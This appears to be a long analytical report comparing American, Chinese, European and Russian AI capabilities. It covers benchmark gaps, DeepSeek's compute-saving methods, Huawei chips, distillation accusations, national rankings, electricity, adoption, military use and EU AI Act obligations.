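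The gap in hacking looks smaller when measured in months. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on short tasks. In simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. UK AISI cautioned that one can't predict from this result whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

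On 8 December, UK AISI reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on two simulated networks. On the easier one, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Neither broke into the institute's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. The institute still estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months.

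### European and Russian models

European models have few scores on these scales. Mistral, a French company, is the best-known developer in the EU. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. That was 12 points, or about ten months of progress, below the leading model at the time, OpenAI's o3. It was also more than 4 points below the leading Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, even though Mistral had legal access to better chips than DeepSeek. Mistral has released newer models since, so the score is poor evidence of where Europe stands now.

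Europe does better if Google DeepMind counts as partly European. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025 listed its models under both the United States and Britain. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, topped the index in November 2025. But DeepMind's parent company is American and provides the computing power.

Russia's best-known models, GigaChat from the bank Sber and YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex, don't seem to have scores on any of these scales, so nobody can calculate Russia's lag in the same way. This suggests that few people abroad use them, since testers concentrate on models their readers might choose. In the Artificial Analysis ranking of 8 December, American companies held all top ten places.

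### What the tests leave out

Public comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, and Epoch AI counts from April. Counting from the announcement would add four months to the lag of any Chinese model that matched o3, though the version announced was not identical to the one released. If American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, release dates understate how far behind the Chinese laboratories are.

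Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that distillation can work like a school that teaches pupils to pass exams without fully understanding the subject. But Neaher gave most of the credit for Kimi K3 to Moonshot's talent and resources. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 93% on one mathematics test, against 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on a hacking test, against 74% for GPT-5. Such uneven results could reflect tuning, but the developer may simply have put more effort into mathematics.

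Ability scores also don't measure price, which has changed quickly. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones, but by April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests. In December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs many of them for each task.

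A test also can't show how many people a country could serve. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, so its results don't measure how well the model would run on the chips China can make. Usage data don't show a country's capacity either, because any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days, but some of that traffic may have gone through American data centres.

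## How Chinese laboratories train models with fewer chips

Chinese models trail American ones by months, although China has only a tenth to a fifth of America's computing power. Several Chinese laboratories publish detailed papers on how they use their chips efficiently, but they disclose much less about which chips they use. American companies also accuse them of taking a shortcut by training on the answers of American models.

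### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a laboratory owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, in January 2025. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day, largely because investors had noticed how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's export version of the H100. The work took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days for the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

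2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Both this figure and the one for V3 cover only successful final runs. DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the V3 figure. The servers also do other work for years, so this sum isn't the cost of V3 either.

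SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer had bought the A100s before there were any controls, and by mid-2022 only four other Chinese companies had as many. The H100s would have been illegal, so DeepSeek would have a reason to hide them. CSIS notes that V3's design suits chips with slow connections. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for the final training run, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for experiments.

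### Four ways to save computing power

DeepSeek saves the most computation by using only part of the model for each token. In a "mixture of experts", a small program called a router scores hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses them all. V4-Pro, from April 2026, picks 6 of 384 experts in each layer and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters.

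The experts are spread over many chips, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek hides the delay by letting each chip calculate for one group of experts while it exchanges data for the next. Its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a formula for how fast the connections must be. Sending a token to an expert takes 3h bytes of traffic and 6hd operations, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. V4-Pro's d is 3,072, so there are

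6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144

operations for every byte. A connection of 100 gigabytes a second is therefore enough for a chip that does 614 trillion operations a second, more than an H100 usually manages in 16-bit training. V3 used an earlier form of this trick, which is probably why the H800's slower connections cost DeepSeek so little.

V3 also saves memory. To generate each token, a model uses numbers calculated from all the earlier ones, which it stores to avoid calculating them again. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516 kilobytes per token, while V3 stores a compressed summary of 70 kilobytes, from which it can reconstruct what it needs. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52 on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the same chips can serve more users at once.

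DeepSeek also calculates with shorter numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and an H800 multiplies them twice as fast, but 8 bits can represent only 256 values. If a large table shares one scale, a single huge number makes the steps between values too coarse for all the others. V3 therefore divides its tables into small blocks, each with its own scale, and adds up the results at higher precision. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. V4 uses 4-bit numbers for its experts, which halves their memory again, but existing chips don't calculate any faster with this mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

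The fourth saving, sparse attention, matters most for long texts. Normally a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In about half of V4-Pro's layers, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, scores all the entries with a quick, rough calculation, and reads only the best 1,024. In the other half, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 after a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens in full. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much stored context.

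V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, best shows the combined effect of these savings. Its training took about a quarter less computation than V3's, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token, yet its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's own tests. Some of the improvement comes from better data, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

### Which models learned on Huawei chips

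A model that runs on Huawei chips may have been trained on other chips. "Training" is also ambiguous, because it covers both pre-training, the expensive stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, the cheaper stage that teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

| Model | Parameters, total and active | Training text, tokens | Operations in pre-training | Chips used for training |
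|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion, 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Partly Huawei, the rest undisclosed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Undisclosed |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 1.6 trillion, 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Over 50,000 Chinese chips |
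| Moonshot Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | Undisclosed | 2.2 × 10²⁵ if 35 trillion tokens | Apparently Nvidia |

According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. Huawei didn't specify which part, and DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's paper reports tests of the communication trick on both companies' chips, but the code DeepSeek released for the trick is for Nvidia chips.

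Other teams have since post-trained V4 on Huawei hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes one such project. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the Shenzhen government's claim that a team had post-trained the model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. This is progress, but both teams started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chips ran finished models well but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

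Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, said a year later that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips. When it released the language model GLM-5 in February 2026, it named Huawei's and other Chinese chips as hardware for running it, but that does not show which chips it trained the model on. Tech Buzz China thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

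DeepSeek may soon provide a better test, because it reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays this from a Chinese newspaper, which cited unnamed sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for the run. Two people told The Information that DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*).

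### Meituan's 50,000 chips

The strongest claim so far comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says LongCat-2.0 is the first trillion-parameter model to be both fully trained and run on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*.

The arithmetic is plausible. Because LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters per token, its training needed some 10²⁵ operations, a thirty-third of what the headline size suggests. Tech Buzz China estimates that this took 1.7 million chip-days, or 34 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would then have averaged

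10²⁵ / (1,700,000 × 86,400) ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³

operations a second, including time lost to failures. That is about a sixth of what an H100 does at 40% of its peak speed, so the whole cluster did the work of roughly 8,500 H100s.

Meituan has not named the chip, but says that it had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes and that memory was the main bottleneck. Tech Buzz China infers that it was something like Huawei's 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports a common guess that it was the 910C, which has two dies with 64 gigabytes each. Both could be nearly right if Meituan counted each die as a chip, in which case it had only about 25,000 two-die packages.

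If the chips were 910Bs or 910Cs, they relied heavily on foreign parts. LongCat would then show that Chinese engineers can train a large model on a cluster of Chinese-designed chips, which many people had doubted, but it would be much weaker evidence that China can make those chips without foreign suppliers.

Meituan also says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model after a failure. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how much of the chips' capacity it used. LongCat performs well on some programming tests, but Tech Buzz China places it below the leading models overall.

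### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for about four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates parts of it and warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. DeepSeek reportedly paused its next funding round because the leak annoyed Liang, which suggests that the transcript is genuine.

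Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Liang named computing power as the only thing keeping China's top laboratories from catching up. According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, he put DeepSeek's own resources at about 20,000 H100s. That figure is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's list from early 2025, which totals about 28,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis may have overcounted, or High-Flyer may use some of the chips for trading.

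He also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang valued them at about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or four to one. Tech Buzz China checked that ratio by comparing the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300:

| Task or property | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
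| Generating text | About 3 |
| Arithmetic | About 5 |
| Training a large model | 8 to 10 |

So Liang's ratio is reasonable, even a little cautious, for running models, but far too favourable to Huawei for training them. In training, all the machines in a cluster constantly exchange updates, and one slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. At Tech Buzz China's rates, 16,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about five months to complete the final training run of a model like Kimi K3. Liang was only cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips. He told investors that Huawei would deliver its first training chips in the fourth quarter at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

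DeepSeek has also publicly admitted that it is short of computing power. When it released V4, it said that Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported for Reuters. Pro uses only 3.8 times as many parameters per token as Flash, so most of the price difference probably reflects scarcity. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price Kimi K3 as a discount substitute for American models.

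Liang thought China also wastes chips by spreading them over too many companies, and expected only three or four to remain in real competition. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, considers having many developers a strength, because China can still compete if one or two of them fail. Liang's objection seems stronger for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips in one place.

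### Learning from American models

On post-training, Liang complained more about data than about chips. He said human experts' worked answers cost as much in China as in America, and half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. A laboratory in that position could save a lot of money by collecting a stronger model's answers instead.

In its own research, DeepSeek used distillation to train a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on examples written by R1. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics contest. The same model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and reward instead, which takes far more computation.

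OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic gave the most detailed account so far. It accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
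|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and information from other companies. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which would be useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

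Outsiders can't check any of these claims, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It is also hard to tell how much the exchanges helped. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, all 16 million contain about 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of the text V4 was trained on. But post-training takes far less data, and DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distil R1. By that standard, MiniMax and Moonshot collected a lot, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have helped with a few skills or been mostly for testing.

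DeepSeek replied to the earlier accusation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected for V3 contained some. The Chinese government rejects the accusations, and other critics find them hypocritical because American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking the authors.

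V4's paper describes a step called "on-policy distillation", in which DeepSeek trains a single model to imitate separate specialist models it has already trained for fields such as mathematics and programming. The single model writes an answer, and the specialists supply the probability they would have given to every possible next token. DeepSeek couldn't use Claude as a teacher in this way, because Anthropic doesn't give customers those probabilities, so the description isn't an admission of distilling Claude. DeepSeek could still have used Claude's answers to train the specialists.

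American companies began restricting access to their models before 2026. OpenAI blocked users in China in 2024 and shows only summaries of its models' reasoning. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began sharing information about suspicious accounts. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to help American companies detect it.

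These measures are easy to get around because resellers pass on access and a determined user can always open another account. In November 2026 TechNode carried a report that ByteDance had tightened its employees' access to Claude and to OpenAI's programming agent Codex, even for those who paid for it themselves. Evidently some employees had been able to use both. The gap in test scores widened in the same months, but too much else changed to attribute this to the restrictions.

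### Why savings alone don't close the gap

Efficiency, American chips and answers from American models help at different points, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for American chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, and the South China Morning Post reported after V4's release that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Smuggling and rental have kept the supply going since. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can't replace these chips, because a model needs extensive pre-training before it can make good use of a few million such answers. Distillation probably helps most with programming and tool use, where good examples are expensive.

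The laboratories need so few chips for a final training run because they train efficiently. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do the 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations estimated for Kimi K3 in 64 days. Tech Buzz China thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop such a model. If so, the whole programme would occupy all of DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents for more than five months. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million could do the same work in two days if they were used for nothing else. A Chinese laboratory therefore has enough computing power to develop one good model, but with far fewer experiments and failed runs along the way than OpenAI could manage.

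The chip shortage made these savings more urgent but didn't produce all of them. CSIS traces much of DeepSeek's skill to High-Flyer's years of high-speed trading, where tiny gains in computing speed are worth a lot of money. Google researchers developed the modern mixture of experts in 2017, and V4's training uses Muon, an optimisation method developed by the American researcher Keller Jordan and others. CSIS also found that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's improvements and kept them secret.

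Liang argues that Americans take efficiency less seriously because they don't have to, and that this gives China a lasting cost advantage. That may be true of some companies, but Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with comparatively small training runs. Any company with too few chips to meet customer demand has a reason to use them efficiently.

American companies can also copy most of what DeepSeek does. DeepSeek publishes papers, its models and much of its code, and researchers at American universities reproduced some of its results soon after R1 came out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says developers usually put the savings from such methods into training smarter models. A few of the methods, such as hiding the delay of slow connections between chips, help American companies less because their chips have faster connections.

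## National indicators of talent, money, electricity, adoption and military use

A country also needs researchers to design its AI models, money to pay for them, electricity to run them, and companies and armed forces that use them. Several organisations combine such indicators into one score per country. The rankings below, from Stanford and Harvard, both put the United States first and China second, but the order depends partly on what the researchers chose to count.

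### How the rankings weight their parts

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain that on each indicator the best country gets 100 points, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion. In 2023, for example, the United States produced 61 notable models and China 15. If the worst country produced none, China gets 15/61 of 100 points, or 25. The tool averages the indicators within eight groups and then averages the groups, with these weights:

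| Group | Weight | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Publications, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment, hiring, AI skills |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | National strategy, AI laws passed |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference papers on the subject |
| Education | 5.7% | Degree programmes in English |
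| Public opinion | 5.7% | Social media posts |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of men and women |

Four senior members of the Stanford team chose the weights. They gave education and responsible AI little weight because the data were patchy, although they considered both important.

For 2023 the United States scored 70.1, China 40.2 and Britain 27.2. Users can change the weights, which changes the ranking. If only the economy group counts, Luxembourg replaces Britain in third place with 26.3 points, behind China's 27.1, though it isn't in the top ten with the normal weights. It ranks higher in the economy group because several of the indicators are rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills.

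*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanford later changed the set of indicators. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the newest scores, which are for 2024: 78.6 for the United States, 37.0 for China and 21.6 for India. It also ranks Britain sixth for 2023, while the earlier version of the ranking put it third for the same year. Much of the movement in this ranking may therefore come from changes in method.

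Money and human capital each make up 20% of the AI score in Harvard's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025). Algorithms, computing power and data make up 15% each, the accuracy of the best models 10%, and regulation and international engagement together 5%. In the index, China leads the United States in human capital and data, which make up 35% of the score. If China's average lead in those two areas were as large as America's average lead in the rest, China would rank first if the two made up more than half of the score.

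The index measures computing power by the number of supercomputers on a public list, to which Chinese operators have largely stopped reporting. China and Europe therefore receive similar scores for computing power, and Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is poor. Both universities award points for each AI law a country passes, so their rankings can't show whether strict regulation holds a country back.

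Europe ranks third in AI in the Harvard index, roughly level with China, though the index defines Europe as seven countries, including Britain and Turkey. Across all five technologies in the index, Russia ranks tenth of 25 countries. Britain ranks fifth in Stanford's ranking for 2024. Stanford includes Russia despite having only 55% of the data for Russia for 2023, and fills the gaps with the median of all countries.

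Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), a trade-press ranking that tries to measure the whole AI economy, puts China first, Sweden third, Germany sixth, the United States tenth and Russia 22nd of 24. Because rankings differ so much, the separate indicators are more useful than the total scores.

### Researchers and where they work

Harvard counts publications, and by that measure China has the most human capital in AI, followed by Europe and the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts researchers and developers, and by that measure the United States has the most. But the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

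American laboratories employ many people from China. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. At NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, the share of researchers who had begun their careers in China rose from 29% in 2019 to about half in 2025.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looked at 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations and had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China. Because they all already had American jobs in 2019, this is weak evidence about today's graduates. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been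 affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, as would be expected in a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers.

Talent can make up for some of the missing chips, as DeepSeek's savings in computation show, but hardly for all of them. In the formula that Tadepalli used, a country with a tenth of the computing power needs 6.6 times as many researchers to keep pace. China accounts for 17.8% of AI publications, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. Even by that measure, China would have 6.6 times as many researchers as the United States only if the American share were below 3%, and it is well above that.

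### Private and state money

American AI companies received $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese ones received, according to CIW, which cites Stanford's data. These figures leave out most of what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue.

Private investment figures leave out much of China's state money. Guidance funds, which officials steer but outside investors partly finance, put about $2.2 billion into Chinese AI in 2023, according to Rosenbach and colleagues. Private investment that year was $7.8 billion in China and $67.2 billion in the United States. Adding the guidance funds to China's total reduces the American lead from about nine times to about seven.

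In 2025 China announced a $138 billion state-backed fund, which Stanford HAI lists among the year's main events. The fund was to raise and invest that sum over 20 years, an average of about $7 billion a year, in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Even if all $7 billion went to AI, American investment in 2025 would still have been 15 times China's. The US government itself spends little by comparison. Its AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

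Money is a poor substitute for chips. It can pay for smuggled or rented chips and for new factories, but it can't buy a licence for the best American chips, and factories take years to build. The consultancy BCG (2026) nonetheless thinks China has continued to close the gap in computing power, but Epoch AI found that China's share of chip ownership fell up to the end of 2025.

### Electricity and the "electron gap"

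Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the EU has in total.

Data centres in the United States often wait for grid power. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency, and waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) also cites environmental reviews as a cause of delay. Xinhua reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to be 70 gigawatts short, or 33 if they use their own gas generators, fuel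 cells and nuclear power. Some companies have begun converting old aircraft engines into generators, which can start supplying a data centre in about two years.

OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI if this "electron gap" persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will eventually far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity. OpenAI and Musk's companies want permits for power plants sooner. Xie (2026) argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that models are becoming interchangeable, so price will decide the contest, and price depends on electricity. Li (2026) also writes in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that electricity may be among the deciding factors.

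A country with plenty of cheap electricity can use inefficient chips that would be too expensive to run elsewhere. In late 2025 several Chinese provinces reportedly offered to halve the electricity bills of data centres that used Chinese chips, because those chips needed more power for the same work.

But China has far more electricity than it has chips to use it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of power for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026 need

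870,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 1.8 gigawatts

Running the chips all year would take 16 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.15% of China's electricity. Chips a quarter as efficient would still need only 0.6%, and building more power stations would not increase China's supply of chips.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost. An Ascend 950DT, counted as half an H100-equivalent, would use about 9,400 kilowatt-hours a year at Horinger's rate. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $750 a year, or less than $4,000 over five years. The chip itself costs about $20,000, so halving the price of electricity would save less than a tenth of the chip's price over those five years, which weakens Xie's argument.

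The power shortage threatens American growth more than it helps China. Even if the United States had to switch off a third of its AI chips, a fivefold lead in computing power would still be slightly more than threefold. China's surplus would matter more if its memory makers did very well. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's rate. China could supply that with about a tenth of the capacity it plans to add in a year, while the United States would struggle to connect that much so quickly.

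### Use by companies and the public

Estimates of how many people use AI differ mostly because of definitions. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population. Microsoft, using data on software and device use, estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. Its figure for China may be too low because it probably has less data on what people do on Chinese phones and apps.

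There is no good comparison of AI use by companies in the United States and China. In the autumn of 2025, the US Census Bureau found that about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, and about 17% when it asked about use in any business function. Chinese policy documents mostly give targets. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027, but does not make clear how officials will measure this. China also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but this is weak evidence of AI use because many factory robots only repeat programmed movements.

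A country can benefit more from a slightly weaker model if it is widely used, but each user adds to the demand for chips. Li reports that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI cards in Zhengzhou could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it were used for nothing else. If that is right, one to two million such cards would meet all current demand. Huawei alone makes about 1.5 million chips a year, so China can probably serve its present users, though this would leave fewer chips for training and research. Demand would presumably be higher if computing power were cheaper.

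### Chinese open-weight models abroad

Open-weight models get around this limit because foreign users can run them without any Chinese computing power. Apart from chips and training methods, they come closest to making up for a chip shortage, at least in worldwide use.

Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models accounted for 17% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had more than 40% of the market in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable, but a very small share in most of Europe and North America. American companies use Chinese models too, and the House Homeland Security Committee complained about this in November 2026.

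Downloads are a crude measure, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, while a single download can serve millions of people. In open-source AI software overall, projects based in the United States still attract the most interest, according to Stanford HAI. To gain this reach, the Chinese developers give up revenue they could have spent on the next model, and they can't see how people use a model that runs on someone else's machines.

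### Military use

The Chinese and American armed forces have both made AI a priority. China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, and its armed forces' modernisation goals for 2027 include progress in that direction. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. An American directive from 2023 requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons.

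Purchases give a better idea of what the armed forces are doing. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 budget year. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems by August 2025, had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then.

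China publishes no comparable budget. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found more than 2,800 Chinese military contract awards related to AI in 2023 and 2024, many of them to companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry. Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. A count of public notices misses secret purchases, and one contract may be worth a thousand times as much as another, so these figures don't show which side is ahead.

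A shortage of advanced chips probably matters less for military use than for the commercial market. Some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine can recognise a vehicle after losing their radio link. This requires only a small model and a cheap processor, and China makes more small drones than any other country. Analysing satellite images or planning operations with a large language model takes more computing power, but an army has far fewer users than a public chatbot. The Chinese government could also give its armed forces priority for scarce chips. The shortage would hurt most in uses that need the best available model, such as finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's software.

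## How the four powers regulate AI

The Stanford and Harvard rankings count AI laws, but a count doesn't show what the laws require. A hypothetical product makes the differences between the four powers easier to see. Suppose a company with annual revenue of €1 billion has trained a language model using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Kimi K3 probably needed. In December 2026 it wants to offer the model to the public as a chatbot in all four places.

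### The European Union

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without prior approval. Since August 2025, however, the AI Act has required developers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties.

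Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The imaginary model took twice that, so the company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is hard to apply to foreign models whose developers publish little. The estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training is 3% below the threshold, and no outsider's estimate is that precise. Later training also counts, and may well put V4-Pro over the threshold.

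Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, assessing borrowers or marking exams. Sellers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow human oversight. If an employer used the imaginary chatbot to reject applicants, these rules would matter more than those for general-purpose models.

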